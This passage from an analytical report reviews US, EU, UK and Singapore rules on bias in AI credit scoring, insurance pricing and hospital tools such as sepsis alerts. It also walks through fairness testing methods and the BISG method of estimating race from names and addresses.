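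Critics reply that "on the basis of" can refer to effects, since the Supreme Court used those words in *Griggs* to describe barriers that discriminate without intent. Congress rewrote the lending law only five years after *Griggs*, and the Senate committee cited the case in its report and told courts they could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The National Fair Housing Alliance adds that Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited the lending law to intentional discrimination. Those rejections are fairly weak evidence, because bills fail for many reasons.

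Section 805(a) of the Fair Housing Act is a more serious problem for the CFPB. It covers mortgage lending, is worded much like the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and does not mention effects, but the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact. The CFPB responds that the Court drew on a neighbouring clause, which lets property appraisers consider factors other than race. Appraisers would not need that exemption if the law banned only intentional discrimination. The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's exemptions are different because they permit conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a credit score.

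The two laws do differ here, but the CFPB acknowledges in a footnote that Congress added the appraisers' exemption well after it wrote section 805. That timing fits poorly with the CFPB's own premise, taken from a 2024 Supreme Court decision, that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. The critics also have some support from lower courts. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under the lending law and two have assumed that the law allows them, although none of the four examined its text closely.

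The other dispute is about what the effects test made lenders do. The CFPB fears that lenders avoid liability by balancing outcomes between races, which could violate the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. It also thinks the test burdens AI developers and users and so may hold back models that would expand access to credit. The National Fair Housing Alliance objects that the CFPB found no example of racial balancing in five decades. It points instead to changes lenders made in how they treat untaxed income. Disability benefits are often untaxed, so $2,000 of benefits can be worth more to a borrower than $2,000 of wages before tax. A lender that corrects for this measures everyone's ability to repay more accurately. An industry group whose members include the lender Upstart told the CFPB that disparate-impact law supports innovation.

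Lenders can do what both sides describe. Setting separate cut-offs for each race would treat applicants differently because of race. It is much harder to say the same of choosing between two models that each apply one rule to all applicants, although the lender does look at group results in choosing.

### Claims that remain

A lender still may not use race, sex or any other protected characteristic except age as an input to a scoring system, and it may not count old age against an applicant. Disparate treatment also covers deliberate proxies, so a manager who adds postcodes to a model to exclude Black applicants breaks the law. The law is less clear if a machine-learning model learns to predict default from a combination of shopping habits and addresses that happens to correlate with race. Because no one intended that result, the claimant might have to argue that the lender kept using the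 model because of its effect on a racial group, which is hard to prove.

Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. State law can go further. New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted rules in December 2025 that recognise these claims under the state's Law Against Discrimination, including claims about lending and automated decision tools. A national lender might therefore need to test its car loans in New Jersey for effects that the CFPB no longer considers illegal.

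Federal agencies are less likely to bring disparate-impact cases. The Federal Trade Commission has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, as Berry (2026) reported in August in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Private claimants can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the Act, and Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB. But the Act protects a lender that follows an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so a claimant who wins the argument about the statute could still get nothing for credit refused before the ruling.

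Two lawsuits seek to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance, another non-profit and two companies that test lending models sued in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. They argue that the rule contradicts the statute, that the CFPB ignored evidence, and that its acting director lacked the authority to issue the rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing at that point.

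The suits also challenge a change to the ban on discouraging people from applying. The ban now covers only words and images, so it no longer applies to a lender's decision about where to advertise. This matters for software that picks who sees a loan offer online, because people who never see the offer don't appear in the lender's application records, and a comparison of approval rates would miss them.

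It is unclear how much testing will stop. Some commenters expected banks to keep their programmes because of housing and state law. Others asked the CFPB to confirm that lenders may still estimate the make-up of their applicant pool and study the effects of their policies, but the agency declined to put this in the rule. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, two trade groups warned that lenders may stop looking for disparities because regulators could treat an attempt to fix one as disparate treatment. The two testing companies say they have already lost work. They have an interest in reporting losses because they must show harm to sue, but they are also well placed to notice a fall in demand.

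### Reasons for a refusal

The CFPB's amendments left the duty to explain refusals unchanged. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, the applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons. According to the official commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be ones the lender actually used, but the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. For example, "length of residence" is enough, even if the problem was that the applicant had moved recently.

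For a points-based scorecard, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant with people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose those people averaged 5 points for late payments and 3 for income, and the applicant got −28 and −2. The shortfalls are 33 and 5 points, so the lender lists late payments first on the notice. The lender may instead compare the applicant with all applicants, which can produce a different order.

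Complex models are harder to explain because their inputs interact. Suppose a model gives a typical applicant a 5 percent risk of default. Heavy use of existing credit raises the risk to 8 percent, and a short credit history raises it to 7 percent. An applicant with both has a risk of 20 percent. A common method, called Shapley values, adds the two facts in each possible order and averages the increases:

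heavy credit use: ((8 − 5) + (20 − 7)) ÷ 2 = 8 points

short history: ((7 − 5) + (20 − 8)) ÷ 2 = 7 points

The two values add up to the 15-point increase, but they don't show the interaction. Paying down her debts would cut this applicant's risk by 13 points, not 8. Both facts are still accurate reasons for the refusal, which is all Regulation B requires. When a lender uses hundreds of inputs, small changes in the method can also change which four appear on the notice.

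In a 2022 circular, the CFPB wrote that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. A 2023 circular added that lenders cannot simply tick the closest item on the sample form. A lender that based a decision on someone's spending habits would probably have to give more detail than "purchasing history". The duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, so it does not depend on the circulars.

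Specific reasons for a decision let applicants correct errors and sometimes reveal an odd input. But like the notices under Colorado's new law, they are poor evidence of bias because they cover only one person at a time.

### Bank guidance on model risk

Bank supervisors also have guidance on models, but they wrote it to protect banks. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

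Under the guidance, developers should state the model's purpose and test it on data they did not use to build it. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force changes should then review it, which the guidance calls "effective challenge". Validation should normally come before first use and include comparing the model's outputs with actual outcomes. The bank should then monitor the model for signs that it no longer works. The same practices apply to vendors' models, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

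A bank could use the same process to find bias, for example by comparing predicted and actual defaults separately for each group. But the guidance does not mention fairness, bias or discrimination. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences", whereas SR 11-7 referred to adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. The recommended scrutiny also depends on how important the model is to the bank, so a scorecard for a small loan product might get little attention even if it wrongly refuses many creditworthy people from one group.

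Bias becomes a financial risk when it could lead to a lawsuit or a fine. The change to Regulation B makes both less likely, so the two reforms of April 2026 together give banks less reason to look for disparities.

The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve states that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law.

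A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, which produces text or other content, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. Banks are supposed to use their general risk management for both. A large bank therefore has detailed guidance for a statistical credit score, but SR 26-2 gives it none for a chatbot that summarises loan applications for an officer. The agencies planned to ask for public input on both kinds of AI, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

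### Insurance rules in the US

Insurance law is based on a different idea of fairness. States regulate most US insurance, and their laws typically forbid "unfair discrimination", which traditionally means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. Under this standard, insurers can charge more to people with higher expected claims. A factor that predicts claims accurately is considered fair even if it raises prices for one racial group, unless the law specifically bans it.

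The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. It takes effect only in states that issue it, and roughly half had done so by 2025. Under the bulletin, an insurer should have a written programme for its AI systems that covers governance, risk controls, data and vendors. It also encourages insurers to test for errors, bias and unfair discrimination. It does not specify a measure or set a limit, so an examiner can ask to see an insurer's tests but has no figure to compare the results with.

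The association has since developed an evaluation tool, a set of four questionnaires, to help examiners ask consistent questions. It planned to try the tool in about a dozen states in 2026. The questionnaires cover how much the insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data that go into those systems. The questionnaires should make insurers' answers easier to compare, though not necessarily their test results.

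New York went further in a July 2024 circular letter on underwriting and pricing. The letter covers AI systems and external consumer data, meaning information such as purchasing habits that insurers use to supplement or replace traditional facts about a customer. It sets out an assessment much like the three-step test for lenders. The insurer first checks for disproportionate adverse effects on a protected group. If it finds any, it looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it has one, it must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that meets its business needs, and document the search.

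The main difference is who has to look for an alternative. Under the lending test, a claimant normally had to prove that one existed, often without access to the model. New York expects the insurer to look for one before it uses the tool and regularly afterwards. The letter suggests several statistics, including the ratio of favourable outcomes between groups, but sets no thresholds, so an insurer can decide that a small gap is not an adverse effect and stop at the first step.

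A 2021 Colorado law combines the two ideas of fairness. An insurer discriminates unfairly if its use of external data or a model produces a disproportionately negative outcome for a protected group, and that outcome exceeds the reasonable correlation with the underlying insurance practice, including losses and costs. An insurer may therefore be allowed to use a variable that predicts claims, but not if doing so disadvantages a protected group more than the claims justify.

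The state's regulation under this law has applied to life insurers since November 2023, and since October 2025 it has also covered car and health insurers. It requires a governance framework and a record of how the insurer tests for unfair discrimination. The numbers are in a separate draft for life insurance, which Colorado's Division of Insurance published in September 2023. An insurer would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare Black, Hispanic, and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with White applicants. It could allow for factors such as age, sex, tobacco use and type of policy. The draft has these triggers:

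| What the insurer compares | Statistical trigger | Size trigger | If both are met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rates | Probability below 0.05 that chance alone would produce such a gap | 5 percentage points or more | Test the individual variables |
| Premium per $1,000 of cover | The same | 5 percent or more | Test the individual variables |

If White customers pay $1,000 a year for a $500,000 policy and a comparable group pays $1,050, the difference would meet the draft's size threshold for further tests. For approvals, the draft can be much stricter than the four-fifths rule. An insurer that approves 95 percent of White applicants and 89 percent of Black applicants has a selection ratio of 0.94, well above the rule's minimum of 0.8. Under the draft, the 6-point gap would still lead to further tests if it is statistically significant.

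Requiring both triggers means that a large insurer does not have to investigate trivial gaps. But small samples weaken this test too. If an insurer approved 90 of 100 applicants in one group and 82 of 100 in another, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, so the insurer could decline to investigate further. Pooling several years of applications would help.

The test is a draft and is not binding, but it is an unusually useful model for a standard because it specifies the groups, the statistics and the threshold at which an insurer must investigate further. The 5 percent threshold is arbitrary, though it is easier to defend because crossing it starts an investigation and does not by itself prove discrimination.

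### Supervisors in Singapore, the EU and the UK

Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, published voluntary principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency in 2018. The first is that AI-driven decisions should not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless the firm can justify it. This resembles the first two steps of the US test. The principles also let firms use personal attributes such as sex or race as inputs if they can justify doing so, which Regulation B would not allow.

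The regulator then worked with banks, insurers and technology companies in a project called Veritas to turn the principles into methods. A firm using the Veritas fairness method describes the system's purpose and whom it could harm, checks the data and model for bias, measures any disadvantage with a fairness measure it has chosen to suit the harm, justifies its use of personal attributes, and reviews how it monitors the system. The method is more specific than most guidance about how to choose a measure, but the firm still decides how much disadvantage it can justify. The project also released free software for the calculations.

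In November 2025 the Singapore regulator proposed broader guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Unlike SR 26-2, the proposal covers generative AI and AI agents.

In the EU, the European Banking Authority's lending guidelines, which have applied since 2021, call for banks to have procedures that detect and prevent bias in automated credit decisions, but do not specify a test. The AI Act will add duties for credit scoring from December 2027. A revised consumer credit directive, which EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, bars lenders from using specially protected data, such as health information, to assess creditworthiness. It also gives applicants the right to an explanation and human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

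EU courts have gone further than US regulators on what an explanation should contain. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. In 2025, the European Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of how the assessment had used her data. Giving her a copy of the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. Such an answer would reveal the 13-point effect that the Shapley values hid for the applicant with heavy credit use and a short history.

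The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority issued an opinion in August 2025 on insurers' AI systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, such as those for car and home insurance. It expects insurers to make reasonable efforts to remove bias from their data and to monitor outcomes, in proportion to the risk. EU law has also banned insurers from setting individual prices by sex since December 2012. The European Commission's guidance on that ban still allows car insurers to charge by engine size, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, because it treats engine size as a risk factor in its own right. A tester would need claims data to check whether that is true of a particular variable.

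UK supervisors have mostly applied existing rules to AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk have applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Under these principles, banks should make sure that the data behind a model contain no inappropriate bias, a provision missing from the US guidance. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, relies on its 2023 Consumer Duty, under which firms must monitor their customers' results and investigate whether some groups do worse than others. The duty covers loans and insurance, and applies whether a person, a scorecard or a chatbot made the decision. Firms still have to decide which groups to compare and how large a difference needs an explanation.

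## Rules and guidelines for health care

Most rules and guidelines for health care tools set no limit on the gap between groups, and they differ mainly in whether they require anyone to measure it.

A sepsis alert shows the differences well. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage organs within hours. Many hospitals use software that reads each patient's age, vital signs and laboratory results and warns staff when the risk looks high. Suppose a hospital buys an alert from the company that supplies its electronic health records, and that after a year the results look like this:

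| | White patients | Black patients | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developed sepsis | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Alert warned staff in time | 320 | 65 | 385 |
| Share caught | 80% | 65% | 77% |

If the alert worked equally well for both groups, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in 500. But the hospital will see the gap only if someone splits the results by race. The alert catches 77 percent of cases overall, which seems acceptable.

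### The US civil-rights rule

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. The ban covers nearly all hospitals and many insurers. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) added a provision on decision tools, 45 CFR 92.210.

The provision covers any tool, automated or not, that an organisation uses to support clinical decisions. The examples in HHS's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2024) range from AI models to a paper flowchart for rationing care in an emergency, and include the software insurers use to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. The provision does not cover billing, scheduling or staffing tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions.

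An organisation has three duties:

- It must not discriminate through its use of these tools. This has applied since 5 July 2024.
- It must make "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. This duty is ongoing and began on 1 May 2025.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. This also began on 1 May 2025.

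The duty to identify a tool depends on the tool's inputs, which are a poor guide to whom it harms. The sepsis alert uses age, so the hospital has to list it. HHS accepts that using age often has a sound clinical purpose and may need little mitigation. The hospital could note that older patients get sepsis more often and end its review, without ever comparing Black and White patients, because race is not an input.

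HHS knew about this problem but decided not to make organisations look for every indirect measure of a protected characteristic, because there are so many. It told them instead to be careful with tools known to use one. The general ban still covers these indirect measures, so a patient could complain about a tool like the one Obermeyer and colleagues studied, which used spending to measure illness. But someone would first have to discover that the tool did this.

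### What counts as a reasonable effort

The HHS Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the provision, gave examples of possible steps in a January 2025 letter to health organisations, *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025). To identify risky tools, a hospital might read medical journals, consult a registry of AI tools, or ask vendors which inputs their products use. It might also test whether a tool's output changes with the patient's recorded race or sex. To reduce the risk, it might write policies, train staff, let them override the tool, audit its performance in real use, or tell patients about it.

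The letter's clearest example is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. An older version, from 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 if staff entered the patient as Black. A lower result means worse kidney function, and US patients generally start to build up waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but a Black patient of the same age and sex with the same blood test would get 18 × 1.159, or 20.9, and would not. A hospital can remove this risk by switching to a newer equation that ignores race. If it keeps the old one, the office expects it to make reasonable efforts to ensure that patients entered as Black don't lose referrals they would otherwise have received.

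Changing a patient's recorded race exposes the problem in the kidney equation. The same test would not reveal a problem in the sepsis alert, because the alert has no field for race and would return the same score both times.

Another example in the letter suggests how the alert's gap might arise. Pulse oximeters, the clips that measure blood oxygen through a fingertip, can overestimate oxygen levels in patients with darker skin. When that happens, an alert that uses the readings would underestimate how sick the patient is. The office says hospitals may need to train staff to look for other signs of respiratory trouble. Oximeters do not take race as an input either, so the office seems to expect more caution than the wording of the duty to identify tools requires.

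How much effort is reasonable depends on the organisation's size and resources, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer told it about possible discrimination, and whether it has a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer has to do more than a small practice.

The rule sets no measure of bias or limit on it. Some commenters wanted HHS to require specific steps, such as staff training, written policies and annual reports. HHS agreed that many of the suggestions were good practice but declined to require any of them, because it wanted to balance the risk of discrimination against the burden on providers. That concern is fair for a rural clinic with no one who can analyse data, but less persuasive for a hospital with thousands of patients. The rule could have required more of large organisations, since their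 size already counts in judging their efforts.

Enforcement is also difficult. The office investigates complaints case by case, but patients seldom know that a tool scored them. HHS declined to require hospitals to tell them, citing the cost and how often hospitals change tools, but it said it would open compliance reviews as well as respond to complaints.

Two changes to the surrounding rules have left the provision on decision tools intact. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, and the October 2026 rule on health-record software, described below, amends other parts of the regulations. Enforcement may be weaker than the text suggests because, under an April 2025 executive order, federal agencies must give low priority to disparate-impact cases. The sepsis alert would be such a case, since nobody intended the gap.

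### Labels for predictive tools

Hospitals usually have to ask the vendor what is in a tool. Between January 2025 and late December 2026, federal rules entitled some hospitals to part of this information.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies electronic health-record software. Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals rely on certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Under a rule that ONC issued in 2024, certified software with a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about the tool, which ONC calls "source attributes" or an AI "model card".

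According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the attributes covered who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how the developer validated it, how well it performed, and how it would be maintained. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that the label had to be in plain language and show whether the tool used particular demographic data or social factors that affect health. Developers also had to manage the tools' risks and publish a summary of how they did so.

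Several of the attributes dealt with bias. The developer had to describe how it had tried to make the tool's output fair and report a fairness result on its test data. It also had to give results on outside data or state that none were available. This made the label one of the few binding US requirements to report a subgroup result in health care.

However, the developer could choose which measure to report. If half of the sepsis alerts were correct in each racial group, the developer could report equal predictive value and leave out the share of cases caught in each group, even though patients can die when sepsis is missed. The developer's test data might also come from hospitals where the gap between groups was much smaller.

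ONC's *Decision support interventions* explains that the requirement covered only tools that a record-software developer supplied with its certified product. The hospital in the example bought its alert from its record-software developer. If it had bought one from a separate company, that company would not have had to fill in the label.

HHS designed the label and the civil-rights rule to work "in tandem". The label would show a hospital whether a tool measured race, sex or age, and the hospital would have to deal with the risk of discrimination. This is partly why HHS asked so little of hospitals. When commenters protested that hospitals could not know how vendors had built their tools, HHS pointed to ONC's disclosure rule and did not require hospitals to obtain the data themselves.

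### The end of the labels

ONC published a rule called HTI-5 on 28 October 2026 that removes the source attributes and the associated risk-management duties, effective 28 December. As of early December, developers still had to provide the label for a few more weeks.

ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) justifies the overall rule as a way to reduce the burden on developers. ONC expects developers to have more time to support hospitals and doctors, and expects easier certification to attract competitors, giving buyers more choice. When ONC proposed dropping the model card in December 2025, it gave more specific reasons, which Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The government expects the rule to save $1.5 billion,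 according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026), but that figure covers the whole rule, most of which has nothing to do with AI.

ONC had proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria but removed 14 in the final rule, which Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, describes as significantly scaled back. The final rule kept the proposed cut to the model card. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of electronic health record software, welcomed several of the final changes but did not mention AI in its statement.

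The argument from clinical utility has some force, because a nurse responding to a sepsis warning isn't going to read about training data, and a label that nobody reads wastes money. But a label like this is most useful months earlier, when a hospital is deciding what to buy. Evidence of benefit would also have been hard to collect, because ONC proposed dropping the requirement when it was less than a year old. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2025) called the model cards narrow in scope but counted them among the only federal transparency safeguards for AI in health care.

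A hospital can still write the same questions into its contracts. A large hospital group can probably get answers, but a small hospital that depends on one supplier may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

HTI-5 also affects the civil-rights rule, under which one factor in judging a hospital's efforts is whether the developer told it that the tool might discriminate. Hospitals still have a duty to reduce discrimination, but without the label they will receive fewer such warnings, so it will be easier for them to show that they did what was reasonable with the information they had.

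### What the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including some software, before companies can sell them. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for devices that use AI. The draft recommends that they use data that represent the patients the device is meant for, and report performance both overall and for subgroups defined by traits such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. It also recommends that they tell users about known gaps in performance.

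For the sepsis alert, this would mean showing the share of cases it caught among Black patients in the manufacturer's study. But the draft sets no limit on how large a gap is acceptable, so FDA reviewers would have to weigh a 15-point gap against the alert's benefits. The agency was more specific about pulse oximeters, which have a single function that can be measured. In a separate draft from the same month, it called for testing them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

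Many decision tools do not need FDA review. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software for administrative support, including the analysis of past insurance claims to predict future use of care. This exemption probably covers the tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

The Act also excludes software that supports doctors' decisions, if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic devices.
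- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It gives recommendations to health professionals, not to patients.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

The last condition assumes that a doctor who can see a tool's reasoning can catch its mistakes. A doctor may catch a wrong dose this way, but bias rarely shows up in a single patient's score.

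Sepsis alerts are unlikely to qualify for the exemption from regulation as medical devices, because staff have to act too quickly to review the reasoning. FDA guidance from 2022 listed software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm as an example of a device. The agency relaxed its approach in January 2026, mainly for tools that give a doctor a single recommendation. Sepsis tools can be authorised as devices, as Sepsis ImmunoScore was in April 2024.

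The FDA reviews a device before most patients encounter it. HHS gave this as a reason for regulating hospitals as well, since using a device in a new setting can introduce bias that was absent from the manufacturer's study. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for medical devices start in August 2028.

### Guidelines for datasets, studies and developers

Researchers and clinicians have written their own guidelines, all voluntary. The guidelines' names are easy to confuse, but the guidelines apply to different stages of a tool's development and use.

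**STANDING Together** (2024) makes 29 recommendations about health datasets, 18 for people who document them and 11 for people who use them to build or test tools. Those who document a dataset should describe whom it includes, whom it leaves out and why, how staff recorded traits such as ethnicity, and any known biases. Those who use it should identify in advance the groups that the tool could put at risk, then compare the tool's performance across them. For the sepsis alert, good documentation might show that the data count patients as having sepsis only once a doctor has diagnosed it. If doctors recognise sepsis later in Black patients, the alert will also be late for them, and a test on the same records may not reveal the delay.

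**TRIPOD+AI** (2024) lists 27 items that a published study of a prediction model should report. They include known health inequalities between groups, any steps taken to make the model fair, and performance figures with confidence intervals, both overall and for key subgroups. If a study of the alert followed the checklist, readers would expect to see results by race, or at least notice if they were missing. But the checklist doesn't require a tool to work equally well for every group, so a study could follow it fully and report that the tool catches 80 percent of cases in White patients and 65 percent in Black patients. Researchers also decide which subgroups are key, and could choose age and sex but not race.

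**PROBAST+AI** (2025) is for people who judge other people's studies, such as systematic reviewers or a hospital committee choosing a product. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The "bias" in its name mostly refers to study methods that make a model look better or worse than it is, rather than to unfairness to a group. For example, a sepsis model that uses an order for antibiotics as an input may score well because a doctor already suspected sepsis. PROBAST+AI does direct assessors to consider fairness, but a study can earn a "low risk of bias" rating even if the tool it describes works badly for Black patients, so a hospital manager could easily misread that rating in a review.

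**FUTURE-AI** (2025) covers AI tools from design to monitoring after launch. An international group of 117 experts agreed on 30 recommendations under six principles, the first of which is fairness. The group recommends that developers identify likely sources of bias with clinicians and patients, collect data on relevant traits where the law allows, and evaluate the tool's fairness. It expects more from tools meant for clinical use than from early research, and it lets developers choose the fairness measure and the size of an acceptable gap.

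These guidelines rely on journals, funders and buyers to enforce them. A journal can refuse a paper that omits subgroup results. But a developer can sell a sepsis alert without publishing a study of it, so one that expects an embarrassing result can avoid the checklist by not publishing.

### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and others. The guidance has seven elements, including governance, monitoring and a process for assessing risk and bias. Under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors whether they tested for bias and whether the training data resemble the hospital's own patients. Hospitals should also check tools locally and keep monitoring them.

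The guidance is voluntary and contains no numbers. It could still become influential, because hospitals take the Joint Commission seriously and the two organisations planned a voluntary certification based on it. Like a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, the certification would mostly show that a hospital had a process. The hospital in the example could have such a process and still monitor only the overall catch rate.

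In March 2026, ISO and IEC began work on a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 26312, on bias in AI tools that health organisations buy and use. This is closer to what a hospital needs than most other technical standards on bias, which are written mainly for developers, who can change the model. A hospital usually can't, but it can choose a different product, set a different alert threshold, or stop using the tool. A useful specification would list the results a hospital should demand before buying a tool and those it should calculate afterwards. It would also have to work for hospitals with no data scientists, so the committee may be tempted to settle for a checklist.

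### One alert under each text

The table shows what each text would require for the sepsis alert.

| Text | Who has to act | Force in early December 2026 | Is a subgroup result required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Hospital | Law | No. An audit is one of many possible efforts |
| ONC source attributes | Developer of the record software | Law until 28 December | Yes, on a fairness measure the developer chooses |
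| FDA draft guidance on AI devices | Manufacturer | Recommendation | Yes, if the FDA treats the alert as a device |
| STANDING Together | Dataset owners and developers | Voluntary | Yes, for groups identified in advance |
| TRIPOD+AI | Authors of a published study | Voluntary, unless a journal insists | Yes, for subgroups the authors consider key |
| PROBAST+AI | Reviewers of a study | Voluntary | No. Reviewers judge the study's methods |
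| FUTURE-AI | Developer | Voluntary | Yes, through an evaluation of fairness |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Hospital | Voluntary | No. A documented assessment of bias can be enough |
| ISO/IEC TS 26312 | Health organisations | In development | Not settled |

The rules and guidelines that call for results by patient subgroup apply to developers and researchers, who usually test a tool on patients from elsewhere. Hospitals have the records of the patients the tool actually scores, but a hospital can satisfy the rules and guidelines written for it by stating that it considered bias. If a gap between patient groups comes from a hospital's own oximeters, or from how its nurses respond to the tool's alerts, a developer's study will probably miss it.

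The missing calculation requires only a list of the hospital's 500 sepsis patients from last year, with their recorded race and whether the alert warned staff in time. Small patient numbers are a harder problem. A hospital with ten Black sepsis patients a year would have to pool several years of records or combine its figures with those of other hospitals that use the same product. The vendor is well placed to organise this because it knows its customers, but from 28 December no federal certification rule will require it to report how the alert performs for different groups.

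## Tests on records of past decisions

The most common test a standard can require uses past decisions. A tester takes people whose outcomes the organisation knows, runs the tool on their records as they stood on the day of the decision, and compares the results by group. Nobody loses a loan or a treatment because of the test, and a lender with well-organised records can finish it in days. The tester needs the tool's inputs and each person's group and outcome. Organisations nearly always have the inputs, but most US lenders have no record of their applicants' race, and no lender knows whether the people it refused would have repaid.

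### Running the test

A developer normally sets some records aside for testing before building the tool. A lender with 20,000 old loans might build its scorecard on 14,000 and test it on the other 6,000, because a model tends to score better on the cases it learned from. The inputs must also date from before the decision. If the file shows a balance that the lender updated after the borrower stopped paying, the test will overstate the tool's accuracy.

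The tester then fills in a table like the earlier one for groups A and B, calculates the chosen measure for each group and adds confidence intervals. A difference between the groups is a disparity, which does not by itself show that the tool is faulty, because a gap in approval rates can also come from unequal incomes or chance. France's banking and insurance supervisor, ACPR (2026), separates disparity, bias and discrimination, and treats discrimination as a judgement that depends on norms and context.

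Ferrara proposes two tests for finding the reason behind a gap. One takes the tool's ranking of applicants and removes the part that legitimate facts such as income can explain. It does the same to the group label, then checks whether the two remainders are correlated. If income and debts account for the whole gap, there is no correlation. The test works even when the tester cannot see inside the tool.

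The other test calculates how much each input contributed to each decision, using the Shapley values that lenders also use to explain refusals. A second model then predicts each applicant's group from those contributions. If its predictions are better than chance, the inputs contribute differently to decisions about the two groups, and the tool fails even if their approval rates are identical. This seems too strict for lending. When one group earns less, income will contribute differently to its members' scores, and the second model can probably use that difference to predict group, so almost any tool that uses income would fail.

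### Estimating race from names and addresses

Regulation B generally bars US lenders from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. Home mortgages are the main exception, because a separate law requires lenders to collect the data. The ban keeps the information from loan officers who might misuse it, but it also makes it harder to check their decisions for bias.

Testers of car loans and credit cards therefore estimate race. The CFPB described its method in *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014). The method, called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding or BISG, has three steps:

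1. Look up the applicant's surname in a census list of 151,671 names, which gives the share of people with that name in each of six racial and ethnic groups.
2. Place the address in a small census area, and find what share of each group's US adults lives there.
3. For each group, multiply the two shares. Then divide each product by the total, so that the six probabilities add up to 100 percent.

The CFPB illustrates the calculation with someone called Smith who lives in California. It uses the whole state to keep the arithmetic simple.

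| Group | Share of people named Smith | Share of the group living in California | Product | Probability for this Smith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 73.35% | 7.91% | 5.80% | 72.0% |
| Black | 22.22% | 6.03% | 1.34% | 16.6% |
| Hispanic | 1.56% | 27.76% | 0.43% | 5.4% |
| Multiracial | 1.63% | 17.52% | 0.29% | 3.5% |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 0.40% | 33.35% | 0.13% | 1.7% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 0.85% | 7.86% | 0.07% | 0.8% |

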